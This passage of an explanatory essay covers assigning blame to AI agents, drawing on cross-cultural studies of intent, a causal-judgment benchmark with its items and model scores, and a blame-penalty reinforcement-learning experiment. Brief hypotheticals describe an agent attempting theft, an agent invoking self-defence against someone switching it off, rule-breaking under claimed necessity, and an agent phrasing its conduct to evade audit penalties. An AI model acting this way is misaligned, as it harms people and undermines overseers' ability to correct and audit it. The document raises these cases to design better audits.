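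Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had first given the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15, then gave the victim 25, the company 30 and the user 45. In 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Much of that came from scaling up the remaining shares in proportion, but in 27 per cent of cases the victim or the user gained more than scaling would explain. An auditor who reports shares of fault should therefore decide where an AI's share goes before asking anyone to assign it. Otherwise, some of it may go to the victim.

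## Accidental and intended harm judged in ten societies

Carro and Lagnado's participants lived in the UK and the US, and they mostly blamed whichever party had chosen the theft. An audit that copied their judgments would weigh intention heavily. People in some societies give intention much less weight and may judge an accident almost as harshly as a deliberate wrong. A developer who wants a formula to match human blame therefore has to decide whose judgments to use.

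Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) made the largest comparison in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies that live by hunting and gathering, herding or small-scale farming. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

### The same stories in ten places

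Each person heard four stories in which a man hit someone, took another person's bag, poisoned a village's water or ate a forbidden food. In one story the man acted on purpose, and in another he acted by accident, for instance because he mistook the bag for his own. The other two left his intention unstated but gave him a reason to do it or a reason not to, such as seeing that the bag held something expensive or nothing of value. Stated intentions and motives had similar effects, so Barrett and colleagues combined them into "high intent" and "low intent".

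Participants used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, whether the man should be punished or rewarded, and what other people would think of him. The interviewers did not ask about blame, but the answers to these three questions were positively correlated.

On average across all the societies, high intent made the odds of a judgment one point more severe five times as high, but the effect varied greatly between societies. *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, a later analysis of the same data by Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, gives the effect size for four of them in standard deviations.

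| Society | How much more severely people judged high-intent acts |
|---|---|
| Storozhnitsa, Ukraine | 1.80 |
| Los Angeles | 1.35 |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 0.85 |
| Hadza, Karo Batak, Martu, Shuar and Tsimane | Between the two Western societies and the last two rows |
| Himba, Namibia | No statistically significant difference |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 0.08, not statistically significant |

The Hadza belong in the middle group overall, but they resembled the Himba and the Yasawans in their judgments of theft and poisoning, where intent made little or no difference.

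The effect of intent also depended on the kind of wrong. High intent multiplied the odds of a more severe judgment by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. Earlier studies had also found that intent counts for less when an act is disgusting or impure. However, *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer experiments that gave people matching information about intent in disgusting and harmful cases. Intent then mattered equally in both, even in Iran, where purity is an important moral value.

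Barrett and colleagues also tested excuses, using stories in which one man hits another. Almost everywhere, people judged the man much less severely if he acted in self-defence or needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire (necessity). Insanity and honest mistakes were strong excuses in the two Western societies but not excuses in Yasawa. No society excused a man who hit a weak person to toughen him up, sincerely believing this was praiseworthy although his community disagreed. Barrett and colleagues describe self-defence and necessity as excuses in every society, but Curtin and colleagues report that nobody collected the data on excuses from the Himba, so the evidence covers nine societies.

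Curtin and colleagues think that family structure explains part of the variation. They scored each society on how much kinship organises life, for example through clans, cousin marriage and shared land. Intent mattered less where kinship was stronger. For physical harm, this was because people in these societies tended to judge accidents more harshly, while judging intended harm about the same as people elsewhere. But the study covered only ten societies, and the two Western ones were at the low end of the kinship scale, so many other differences between the societies could produce the same pattern.

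### Sperber's objection

The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the study in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a 2016 post on the website Cognition and Culture. He doubts that the terms for "bad person" and "punishment" are close enough in meaning across the languages for a numerical comparison. He also notes that the Yasawans judged every act equally mildly, whether or not it was intentional. They may simply have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer.

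The theft story illustrates Sperber's worry about local knowledge. It takes place among strangers, but nearly all Yasawans know one another, and earlier fieldwork found that they consider it more acceptable to steal from a tourist resort than from a fellow villager. The effect of intent also varied more between societies in the theft story than in any other. Sperber would have preferred each fieldworker to find out which harms the local people judge by intention before designing experiments.

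Barrett accepted many of these criticisms and said that differences in how people interpreted the stories might explain some or even all of the variation. He defended the design as a trade-off, since a team cannot compare many stories in many societies and also explain every local pattern in depth. He considered it a strength that the article did not offer a neat explanation that the data could not support. Thom Scott-Phillips, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that this concession is hard to reconcile with the article's main conclusion. The data show that answers to the questions varied, but not necessarily that moral judgments did.

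*Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, a follow-up in Fiji by McNamara, Willard and colleagues, addresses part of the objection. It compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India, and 561 Canadians and Americans. Yasawans tend to regard other people's thoughts as private and unknowable, and avoid discussing them. Indo-Fijians also live in close family networks but have no such norm. The researchers added failed attempts, in which someone means harm but none results, to compare them with accidental harm.

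On a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good), Yasawans rated accidents 0.20 points worse than failed attempts. Indo-Fijians rated failed attempts 0.85 points worse than accidents, and North Americans rated them 0.50 points worse. This time the Yasawans' answers varied between stories. They rated accidents 0.81 points worse than stories with no violation, and intended harms 0.29 points worse than accidents. So they took intention into account but gave more weight to the outcome.

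On average, Yasawans also rated the accidents midway between "on purpose" and "by accident", more than a point away from the other two groups. Part of the gap in moral judgment may therefore come from how Yasawans judged what the person intended, rather than from how much they think intention matters.

In a second study, McNamara and colleagues asked 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students to list thoughts or actions that God would or would not want, and then to judge similar stories. After listing thoughts, Yasawans judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents, reversing their usual order. If a few questions can change the weight people give to intention this much, a developer could not treat it as a fixed fact about a community.

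### Side effects and explanations

People in different societies can also disagree about whether an outcome was intended. Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, tested 464 people with a story based on Knobe's well-known experiment. In the story, a leader adopts a policy to increase profits, knowing that it will also affect the environment, and says he does not care about that effect. The policy harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other.

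Across three groups of Americans, 83 per cent said the leader harmed the environment intentionally, but only 22.5 per cent said he helped it intentionally. People in Mexico and South Korea showed a similar difference. In Samoa, people more often called the help intentional than the harm. People in Vanuatu showed the same tendency, though it was not statistically significant in the first comparison.

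The formal definition of intention applied to the bank theft implies that the leader intends neither effect, because he would have had the same reason to act if the state of the environment had been fixed in advance. Most Americans therefore disagree with the definition about the harm, and most of the Samoans and Ni-Vanuatu disagree about the help.

Rank seems to explain much of the reversal. The leader in the Samoan and Ni-Vanuatu versions was a High Chief. When Robbins and colleagues made him a commoner, far fewer people said he had helped intentionally (42 instead of 92 per cent in Samoa, and 56 instead of 89 per cent in Vanuatu). People also blamed the commoner for the harm more than they blamed the chief, with average ratings of 5.1 and 3.8 out of 6. But a village in Costa Rica that also has chiefs did not show the reversal. Only 21 people took part there, so this result is weak evidence.

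Blame can also depend on whether people attribute an act to someone's character or to the situation. Park, Vepachedu and colleagues (2025), in *Not That Important Why You Did It*, tested how closely these attributions are linked to blame. Earlier research had found that people in East and South Asia explain behaviour more by situations than Americans do. This ought to make them more lenient, yet they often blame and punish at least as harshly. Park and colleagues suggest that people in these regions give such explanations less weight when they assign blame.

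In one study, 223 people in the US rated how much blame people deserved for acts such as using a cousin's stolen credit card, then said whether each act reflected the type of person or the situation. The coefficient linking these explanations to blame was 0.42 for participants who saw themselves as more independent and 0.20 for those who saw themselves as more interdependent, or bound up with their group. In another study, the coefficient was 0.38 for 91 European American students and 0.23 for 76 East Asian American students. Two further studies found the same difference for punishment.

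These participants were all recruited in the US, so the results are weak evidence about people living in Asia. Participants also rated blame before they explained the behaviour, and some may have chosen an explanation to fit the blame they had already assigned. If the finding holds, it affects the choice of N, the number that controls how much costs reduce the degree of blameworthiness. Hard circumstances are one reason a better action can be costly, so a model of people who give them less weight would need a larger N.

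### Disagreement about causes and disagreement about blame

Two communities might blame an agent differently because they disagree about what caused the harm, or because they agree on the cause and the intention but draw different conclusions from them. Only the first kind of disagreement would count against the Halpern–Pearl definition, because the second is about how to combine the definition's result with other information.

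The evidence from Barrett's and McNamara's teams is about the second kind. Their stories make clear who did what, and neither team asked participants what caused the outcome. Park and colleagues measured "causal attribution" as a choice between character and situation as explanations of an act. This measure does not show whether people consider the act an actual cause of the harm.

Communities can disagree about how the world works. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) lists failed crops and the deaths of children among the feared consequences. A modeller who shared this belief would write an equation in which the harvest depends on incest, and others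 would reject it. Both sides could still apply the same definition of actual cause to their different models.

There appears to be no cross-cultural experiment on pre-emption, double prevention or the effect of broken norms on causal judgments. We therefore don't know whether Yasawans would single out Suzy as the cause of the broken bottle, or rate the professor above the assistant in the story about the pens. The effect of broken norms seems the most likely to vary, though this is a guess, because societies have different norms and give different weight to rank.

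### One accident under two weights

McNamara's results allow a rough estimate of how much weight each group gave to intention. The table shows how many points worse people rated each of the other kinds of story than the stories with no violation. The last column divides the figure for failed attempts, where only the intention was bad, by the sum of the figures for failed attempts and accidents.

| Group | Accident | Failed attempt | Intended harm | Weight on intention (w) |
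|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| Indo-Fijians | 1.13 | 1.98 | 2.49 | 0.64 |
| Canadians and Americans | 0.78 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 0.62 |

Now suppose that an AI agent means to pay a supplier but confuses two firms with almost identical names. The wrong firm keeps the money. A second agent tries to steal the same amount from the company, but the bank blocks the transfer. The first agent has degree of responsibility 1 for a loss it did not intend. The second has degree 0, since its attempt caused no loss, but it did intend one. Let intention be 1 if the agent intended the loss and 0 if it did not, and combine the two measures as

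score = w × intention + (1 − w) × degree of responsibility

| Weight on intention | Agent that paid the wrong firm | Agent that tried to steal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (from Indo-Fijian ratings) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.43 (from Yasawan ratings) | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Changing the weight reverses the ranking, even though the facts, the causal model and both definitions stay the same. A rule that suspended any agent with a score above 0.5 would suspend the would-be thief under one weight and the agent that made a mistake under the other.

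These weights are only illustrative. The Yasawan difference between accidents and failed attempts was small, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.38 points, so the true Yasawan weight could be almost 0.5. A weighted sum is also too simple, because it predicts that an intended harm would be rated as severely as an accident and a failed attempt added together, and all three groups rated it less severely than that.

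A model that leaves out the weight w still implies a value for it. Using the degree of responsibility alone amounts to setting w to 0. Using the degree of blameworthiness is much like setting w to 1, because it would be close to 0 for the honest mistake and high for the attempted theft. All three groups fell between these extremes.

### Whose judgments to encode

With a single weight for everyone, the same conduct would get the same score everywhere, so developers could test an agent against one standard and users could learn what to expect. But somebody has to choose the weight, and most of the available data come from Western countries, which are at one end of the range. Averaging over the ten societies would not solve this, because the average would depend on which societies the researchers happened to visit.

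Using a different weight for each community would respect these differences, but it is hard to say which community's weight an agent should use. Yasawans and Indo-Fijians both live in Fiji, yet their weights fall on opposite sides of 0.5. An agent that handles payments for a hotel there might work for both groups and run on software written in California. There is also little evidence for setting the weights, since Barrett's team interviewed an average of only about 32 people per society.

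Copying a community's judgments faithfully would also copy its partiality. The Samoans and Ni-Vanuatu blamed a commoner more than a chief for the same harm. Kupfer and colleagues describe an American study in which strong partisans were less willing to accept excuses from political opponents than from their own side. Few developers would want either bias in an audit, so they would have to decide which parts of a community's judgment to keep.

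Barrett and Saxe argue that people everywhere consider intentions in some contexts and ignore them in others, which is a further reason to doubt that each community gives intent a single weight. In the 2016 data, the effect of intent varied about as much between kinds of wrong as between societies (variances of 0.25 and 0.26). People in Madagascar who disregard intention when judging incest still distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose. Under American law, intention doesn't matter when someone's wild animal injures a person.

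Strict liability, which makes people answerable for a harm whatever they intended, is common elsewhere too. Curtin and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 146 societies and found enough information on 38. Of these, 16 clearly had strict liability and 10 were intermediate cases, though most of the clear cases concerned deaths. Barrett and Saxe reply that many such rules exist to compensate victims, and that the same societies often consider intention when they judge someone's character or decide on a punishment. Americans similarly think that an accident victim should receive compensation even if nobody meant any harm, but reserve punitive damages for conduct such as reckless indifference.

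This suggests that the weight on intention, w, should depend on the purpose of the judgment. An audit that decides who should compensate the company for the misdirected payment could set w near 0. An audit that decides which agent to take out of service should set it higher, because an agent that tried to steal may try again. The low weight also has legal precedent. Kupfer and colleagues list product liability and abnormally dangerous activities among the areas where the law often disregards intention, partly to put the burden of care on whoever can best prevent the harm.

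A developer could also encode only what the groups share. People in all three of McNamara's groups rated intended harm worse than an accident, and no society that Barrett's team asked accepted a different moral belief as an excuse for violence. A constraint based on these points would forbid an agent from deliberately causing harm, even if the agent had concluded that the harm was justified. Very few people would object to that, but it would not settle how to treat accidents and failed attempts. The groups disagree about those cases, and an auditor is most likely to need guidance on them.

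A shared judgment about people may still be wrong to apply to an AI agent. Self-defence excused a blow in all nine societies with data, but an agent that applied this excuse to itself might harm someone who was trying to switch it off. Necessity is nearly as risky an excuse, because an agent could break a rule whenever it believed there was an emergency. The stories tested these excuses only for a man who hits another man, so they are poor evidence about what people would accept from a machine.

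A developer writing a constraint can avoid the weighted sum by setting two separate limits. One is the rule against attempting harm, which would also cover an agent in Billy's position. The other would require the agent to keep the risk of accidental harm low, for example by checking a supplier's account number before paying. Yasawans and Americans could both accept these rules without agreeing on which violation is worse. An audit that has to rank the two agents still has to combine responsibility and intention, so it should report each separately and state the weight it used.

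## A test on 1,093 short stories

Each experiment so far varied one or two features, such as a broken rule or the order of events, but an audit has to deal with all of them together. In *AC-REASON*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) wrote a set of rules that combines the Halpern–Pearl definition with broken norms, intention and timing. They tested the rules on short stories, each followed by a question with one correct answer, Yes or No, such as "Did Kate not putting oil in the machine cause the machine to break down?" They named the collection AC-Bench and later renamed it HCR-Bench.

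### Where the stories and answers come from

The starting point was the causal judgment section of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks for language models. Its 187 questions come from experiments in 30 papers published between 1989 and 2021, and the answer that most participants favoured counts as correct.

Zhang and colleagues removed 54 questions, 46 of them because they asked whether someone acted intentionally, and corrected mistakes in others. They added 30 questions to the remaining 133 by asking about different events in the same stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used these 163 to write 930 new stories with different settings. For example, a machine that short-circuits when two wires touch its battery became a greenhouse tank that overflows when two valves are open.

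GPT-4o also wrote the answers to its own stories, and Zhang and colleagues supplied the answers to the 30 altered questions. Therefore, at most 133 of the 1,093 answers, or about 12 per cent, are based on the judgments of experimental participants.

### The rules applied to an unoiled machine

In one story, Janet works in a factory's maintenance department, and her job is to oil the machines. Kate works in human resources. She knows how to oil the machines but has no duty to do it, even if Janet fails to. Janet forgets to oil an important machine. Kate notices and does not oil it either, and the machine breaks down a few days later.

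Let J be 1 if Janet oils the machine, K be 1 if Kate does, and B be 1 if it breaks down. Then

B = ¬J ∧ ¬K

Either woman could have prevented the breakdown, so both omissions are but-for causes with degree of responsibility 1. To distinguish the omissions, Zhang and colleagues have a language model list the events that contributed to the outcome and check each event for five features.

| Feature | Janet's omission | Kate's omission |
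|---|---|---|
| Enough for the outcome, whatever the others did | No | No |
| Necessary for the outcome (but-for cause) | Yes | Yes |
| Cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition | Yes | Yes |
| Broke a norm | Yes | No |
| Done knowingly, with a foreseeable bad outcome | No | Yes |

The answer then depends on which features the event has:

- If it was both sufficient and necessary, the answer is Yes.
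- If it was neither sufficient nor a Halpern–Pearl cause, the answer is No.
- If it was sufficient but not necessary, as in overdetermination and pre-emption, the answer is Yes for whichever sufficient event came first. If they happened together, the language model compares their norm violations and intentions.
- If it was a Halpern–Pearl cause but not sufficient, the answer is Yes if it broke a norm or someone did it knowingly. Otherwise the language model decides from the order of events whether it was more responsible than the others.

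Kate's omission was a Halpern–Pearl cause and she knew what she was doing, so the rules give Yes, which matches the benchmark's correct answer. They also give Yes for Janet, because she neglected her duty. If Kate had not noticed the dry machine, the equation would be the same, but she would have neither broken a norm nor acted knowingly, so the order of events would decide her case.

The rules only classify events as causes or non-causes, so when the answer is Yes for both women, an auditor cannot use it to determine which of them is more responsible or how large a penalty should be.

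### Earlier or later

The published listing of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm almost certainly contains a slip. They number events from 0 in the order they happen, and in a pre-emption case the listing gives the answer Yes for the event with the highest number, which is the latest. Under that rule, Billy would have broken the bottle and Suzy would not. But their explanation, their proof and the template for the program's answers all use the earliest event. So does one of their examples, in which Louie will win a bet if he makes either a layup or a three-point shot. He makes the layup at the start of the game and the three-pointer at the end, and the benchmark's answer to whether he won because of the layup is Yes.

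A more serious problem arises when several events were all needed and none broke a norm or was done knowingly. Zhang and colleagues write that people favour earlier events when these determine what follows. But they instruct the language model only to judge responsibility by order, without specifying whether earlier or later events count for more. In one published answer, the model picks a man's step onto a slippery patch because it came later than the other events. In another, it picks Zoe's login over Alice's because Zoe logged in first. The same audit could therefore give opposite verdicts on two agents with the same role.

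### How the language models scored

Zhang and colleagues tested nine language models, first with only the story and the question, then with the rules. Answering Yes every time would score 53.8 per cent.

| Language model | Alone (% correct) | With the rules (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 68.1 |
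| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.9 | 67.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 62.7 | 64.8 |

Every model improved, and most of the gain usually came from the rules rather than from listing the features. GPT-4 reached only 64.3 per cent when it listed the features and then answered without the rules. Qwen 2.5 (72B) was an exception, scoring slightly higher without the rules (68.0 per cent) than with them.

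The scores without the rules may understate how well these models could have predicted human answers. The prompt told each model that it was an expert in actual causality solving a "logic-based" problem and did not ask what most people would say.

The rules changed Claude's answer on one version of the story about Tom's two gardeners. In this version, Benni uses the second fertiliser only because Alex has told him the wrong can, and the plants dry out as before. Without the rules, Claude answered Yes when asked whether Benni caused this, because the plants would have been fine without his fertiliser. That is correct under the but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definition, but the benchmark's answer is No. With the rules, Claude answered No because Benni had not acted knowingly and, as Claude read the story, had not broken a norm.

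The Halpern–Pearl feature also contributed less to the best score than the method's design suggests. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much a model's accuracy rose when it judged a given feature correctly. For GPT-4, judging norm violations correctly raised the chance of a right answer by about 38 percentage points, and judging the but-for feature correctly raised it by about 24, but judging the Halpern–Pearl feature correctly made no measurable difference. For Claude, however, the Halpern–Pearl feature added about 42 points.

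### Answers that fit the rules by design

Zhang and colleagues ran their rules on the recorded features of all 930 machine-written stories, and the rules gave the benchmark's answer each time. A language model that identified every feature as the annotations do would therefore score 100 per cent on at least 85 per cent of the benchmark. A model's errors on that part come from reading the features differently or from the comparisons that the rules leave to it, so the score of 71.8 per cent is not the rate at which the rules match human judgment. A newer model might score far higher, but this would be evidence that it reads stories well, not that people judge causes by these rules.

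The annotations involve judgments that can be made to fit the answers. For example, Benni broke Tom's instruction to use only one fertiliser, but he followed what Alex had told him. Zhang and colleagues count only Alex's information as the relevant norm, so Benni broke none and the rules give No. If they had counted Tom's instruction, the rules would have given Yes. Their choice is reasonable, since Benni was misled, but the source data already contained the answer. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of worlds has the same weakness when someone chooses it after seeing the ratings. One master's student made the annotations, using GPT-4's suggestions as a reference, and then checked them several times.

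The annotations do not always follow the features' definitions either. *AC-Bench* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025), the paper published with the data, includes a story in which Bill buys the right half of a pair of bookends and his wife Sue buys the left. Both purchases are marked as knowingly causing a foreseeable bad outcome, although the outcome, a matching set of bookends, is not bad. Under the rules, this mark makes the answer Yes for Bill. Without it, the answer would have depended on the order of events.

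The original 187 questions are a fairer test because Zhang and colleagues had not yet filtered or corrected them. On the 141 questions about causes, the rules raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.7 to 74.7 per cent, or about 17 more correct answers, and all six models tested improved. This evidence is still not fully independent, because the rules summarise findings from the same research that produced the stories, including the work on Tom's gardeners. Stories from experiments published after the rules would be a better test.

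### The Halpern–Pearl verdict by itself

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the Halpern–Pearl definition alone gives the benchmark's answer, but a reader can count this across seven worked examples in the paper and the data description.

| Did this event cause the outcome? | Halpern–Pearl feature | Benchmark answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kate does not oil the machine | Yes | Yes |
| Bill buys one of two bookends | Yes | Yes |
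| Benni uses the wrong fertiliser | Yes | No |
| The black wire touches the battery, as it should, and so does the red one, which should not | Yes | No |
| Valve A is open, as it should be, and so is valve B, which should not be | Yes | No |
| Louie makes the layup that wins his bet | No | Yes |
| Sophia bakes cookies after baking a cake, and her party has dessert | No | No |

The definition and the benchmark agree in three of the seven cases. The layup and the cookies have No in the middle column because neither passes the definition's test alone. If we count an event as a cause when it is part of a cause, as we do in the other comparisons, both become Yes. The definition then agrees with the benchmark about the layup and disagrees about the cookies, so they still agree in three cases. But in all four disagreements, the definition now counts an event as a cause and the benchmark does not.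 The wires and valves follow the same pattern as the professor and the assistant.

Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their method, so three in seven is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The annotated file is public, so anyone could repeat the count on all 1,093 questions. The examples also cannot show what the Halpern–Pearl definition adds to the but-for test, because the two features have the same value in all seven.

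GPT-4o also changed the causal structure when it changed the setting. Louie had already won his bet when he made the three-pointer, but Sophia's cake and cookies were both there when her guests arrived. Either would have provided dessert, so the cake did not pre-empt the cookies. The answer No then depends on which dessert Sophia happened to bake first. Participants might have counted both as causes, but the benchmark contains no human ratings of this story.

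### When people disagree with the majority

People do not score well on these questions. They averaged 69.6 per cent on the 187 original questions, below the 75.0 per cent GPT-4 scored with the rules. On a sample of Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, four people averaged 65.75 per cent, according to a later version of their paper.

Most of these "errors" may be minority opinions. The benchmark treats the majority's answer to each question as correct, so a randomly chosen person gives the correct answer with a probability equal to the majority's share. A question that divides people 51 to 49 gets the same kind of label as one on which everyone agrees, even though nearly half the people are marked wrong on it. If the people who took the test resembled the original participants and answered carefully, an average score of 69.6 per cent means that the average majority was about 70 to 30.

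Many of the original experiments used rating scales, and turning a rating into Yes or No discards even more information. The professor's average rating was well past the midpoint in the original pens experiment and barely past it in the replication, but both would become Yes. Peter's average in the spilled beer story was only slightly below the midpoint and would become No.

This disagreement does not limit how well a rule can score on the benchmark, because a rule that always predicted the majority would score 100 per cent. It limits how often the rule can agree with individual people. If every question divided people 70 to 30, even that perfect rule would agree with a randomly chosen person only 70 per cent of the time. A rule that picked the majority answer on 75 per cent of questions would agree with a random person with probability

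0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60

Two randomly chosen people would agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. GPT-4 sided with the majority more often than a typical person did, and agreed with individuals about as often as they agree with one another. Its lead over the human average therefore does not mean that it understands causation better than people do.

The 65.75 per cent figure is harder to interpret because most answers in the larger benchmark do not come from participants. The four people may have disagreed with the majority, or the benchmark's answer may have been wrong, and four people are too few to tell which.

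A developer who trains an agent on majority labels gives it the same penalty for conduct that 51 per cent of people blame as for conduct that everyone blames. The practical remedy is to train on the share of people who blame the conduct, though someone would still have to decide whether 51 per cent is enough to forbid an action. When a case divides people this evenly, an auditor should report the division, because there is no single human judgment for a formula to match.

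### Language models as stand-ins for people

A developer might skip the formulas and ask a language model what people would think. Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compares more than 20 models, but it tests probability judgments instead of blame. It uses 11 questions that 48 New York University students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each question concerned two independent causes of one effect, in a story about the economy, the weather or society, and asked for a probability from 0 to 100. The stories did not specify how strong the causes were, so there was no single correct answer.

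The closest models ranked the probabilities much as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Step-by-step reasoning brought the less human-like models closer to this level. Yet most models differed from people in two systematic ways. If an alarm has gone off and either smoke or steam could have triggered it, learning that there was steam makes smoke less likely. In such cases, people lowered their estimate of the other cause by only about 10 points, and most models lowered theirs much more. Unlike most models, people also tended to think one cause was more likely when the other was present, although they had read that the two were independent.

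To explain the differences, Dettki and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each set of answers. With C₁ and C₂ equal to 1 for each cause that is present, the probability of the effect is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. If b is 0.2 and a cause has strength 0.7, the effect has probability 0.76 when only that cause is present. If b is 0 and the strength is 1, the probability is 1. Most models were closer than people to the second pattern, treating the stated causes as nearly sufficient and unmentioned causes as unlikely.

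This could matter for blame. Carro and Lagnado's participants evidently imagined other ways the bank's money could have disappeared without the user. A language model that accounted only for the parties in the story might rate the loss as more dependent on them than people would. But nobody in the students' experiment judged who was at fault, and a model could get these probabilities wrong and still predict blame well.

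Neither study tests whether a language model predicts human blame better than a formula. A direct comparison would use both to predict the average and spread of blame ratings for new cases, since the published experiments may be in the model's training data. For a fair comparison, the formulas would also need to include intention and norms.

Even a model that won such a contest would be a risky source of penalties for another AI agent, because the agent could learn to describe its conduct in ways that avoid a penalty. Zhang and colleagues' method is easier to check because the language model identifies who had a duty and who knew what, and a written rule turns these findings into a verdict. An auditor can then dispute one finding, such as whether Kate noticed the dry machine, and work out how the verdict would change. The findings need checking because the seven models with reported accuracy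 on the Halpern–Pearl feature judged it correctly only 64 to 78 per cent of the time.

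## A learning agent penalised for causing a fire

A developer can also calculate an agent's penalty from a causal model, without asking people or a language model who is to blame. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, tried this in a small simulation. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. Over many attempts, or episodes, it learns which actions bring the highest total reward.

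### The camper and the pyromaniac

Albert wants to camp in a dry forest, at either a safe place or an unsafe one. The unsafe place is easier to reach, so it brings a reward of 20 instead of 10, but a campfire there will burn down the forest. The penalty for a burnt forest is 100. A pyromaniac will burn down the forest whatever Albert does.

Albert's total is therefore 10 − 100 = −90 if he camps safely, 20 − 100 = −80 if he camps unsafely, and −100 if he does not camp. An agent that maximises reward camps unsafely, because it loses the forest in every case and the easier site is worth more. Herlau thinks Albert would still deserve blame, since he would have caused the fire. Albert is like the assassin who shoots when certain that another assassin will shoot too.

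Herlau's principle is that an agent is to blame for the outcomes of events it causes, and only for those. The aim is for the agent to lose the 100 points only when a fire is its own fault.

### From a fire to a penalty

The programmer supplies the causal model. A is 0 if Albert does not camp, 1 if he camps safely and 2 if he camps unsafely. P is 1 if the pyromaniac starts a fire, and F is 1 if the forest burns:

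F = 1 if A = 2 or P = 1, and F = 0 otherwise

The programmer also specifies which events in the simulation set A and P. Both start at 0, and once an event changes either variable, that variable keeps its new value for the rest of the episode.

When the forest burns, the program first lists the actual causes of the fire. It uses the original Halpern–Pearl definition, which counts unsafe camping as a cause by itself even if the pyromaniac also lit a fire.

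For each cause, the program then estimates how much the agent hastened it. Let T be the expected number of steps until the event, given what the agent did, and T⁺ the longest the agent could have expected to put it off. The blame score is

1 − T / T⁺

For example, if the agent's choice makes an event likely in 1 step and another choice would have delayed it for 20, the score is 0.95. If nothing the agent does affects when the pyromaniac strikes, T equals T⁺ and the score is 0. The agent learns these times from experience, much as it learns the value of its actions. The program then multiplies the highest score by −100 and adds the result to the last reward of the episode, in place of the full penalty.

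Herlau uses time instead of probability because probability would mislead the agent. An episode ends when the forest burns, so an agent that burns it down first never sees the pyromaniac act. An agent that judged by frequencies would conclude that camping unsafely prevents the pyromaniac's fire. The program avoids this by treating events it has not yet seen as if they would have happened some steps after the episode ended.

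T⁺ also reflects the agent's earlier choices. If the agent makes a dangerous choice and then acts faultlessly until the disaster, T⁺ and the blame both stay high. If the agent returns to safety before the disaster, the blame lapses, so a habitually reckless driver is not to blame for an accident on a day of careful driving.

### What the agent learned

In the experiment, the pyromaniac had a 0.1 chance of starting a fire at each step. Herlau trained each kind of agent 50 times and tested the trained agents on 100 episodes each. In one condition the agent's actions always worked, and in the other they worked 70 per cent of the time. (The paper's text describes these figures as the chance that an action fails, but the results make sense only the other way round.)

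| Measure | Actions always work | Actions work 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, ordinary agent | −80.0 | −82.3 |
| Average return, agent with blame penalty | −90.0 | −90.6 |
| Blame score for the unsafe campfire | 0.989 | 0.741 |
| Blame score for the pyromaniac's fire | 0.002 | 0.016 |

The returns use the original rewards, so −90 means the agent camped safely and the forest burned anyway. The slightly lower returns in the second column come from episodes in which the pyromaniac set the fire before the agent camped. With the blame penalty, unsafe camping is worth about 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 and safe camping about 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, so the agent learns to camp safely.

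### An easy test to pass

The experiment shows that a penalty for causing harm can change what an agent learns. It is a weak test of the blame score, because unsafe camping earns only 10 points more than safe camping, and any score above about 0.1 would have led to the same choice. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would give Albert 1/2, as it gave each assassin, which is high enough. The degree of blameworthiness would be too low, because the fire is certain to happen whatever Albert chooses.

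| Basis of the penalty | Unsafe camping | Safe camping | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fire (ordinary reward) | −80 | −90 | Unsafe |
| Herlau's blame score | −78.9 | 9.8 | Safe |
| Degree of responsibility | −30 | 10 | Safe |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 20 | 10 | Unsafe |

The causal model also treats the two fires as simultaneous, although whichever comes first pre-empts the other. As in the smaller model of Suzy and Billy, whoever comes second therefore gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2 instead of 0. This rarely matters in the simulation, because the episode ends at the first fire. P is normally still 0 when Albert's campfire burns the forest, so the fire depends on Albert in the but-for sense. Unless both fires start in the same step, the but-for test would find the same causes as the Halpern–Pearl definition, so the results are little evidence that the agent needed the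 more elaborate definition.

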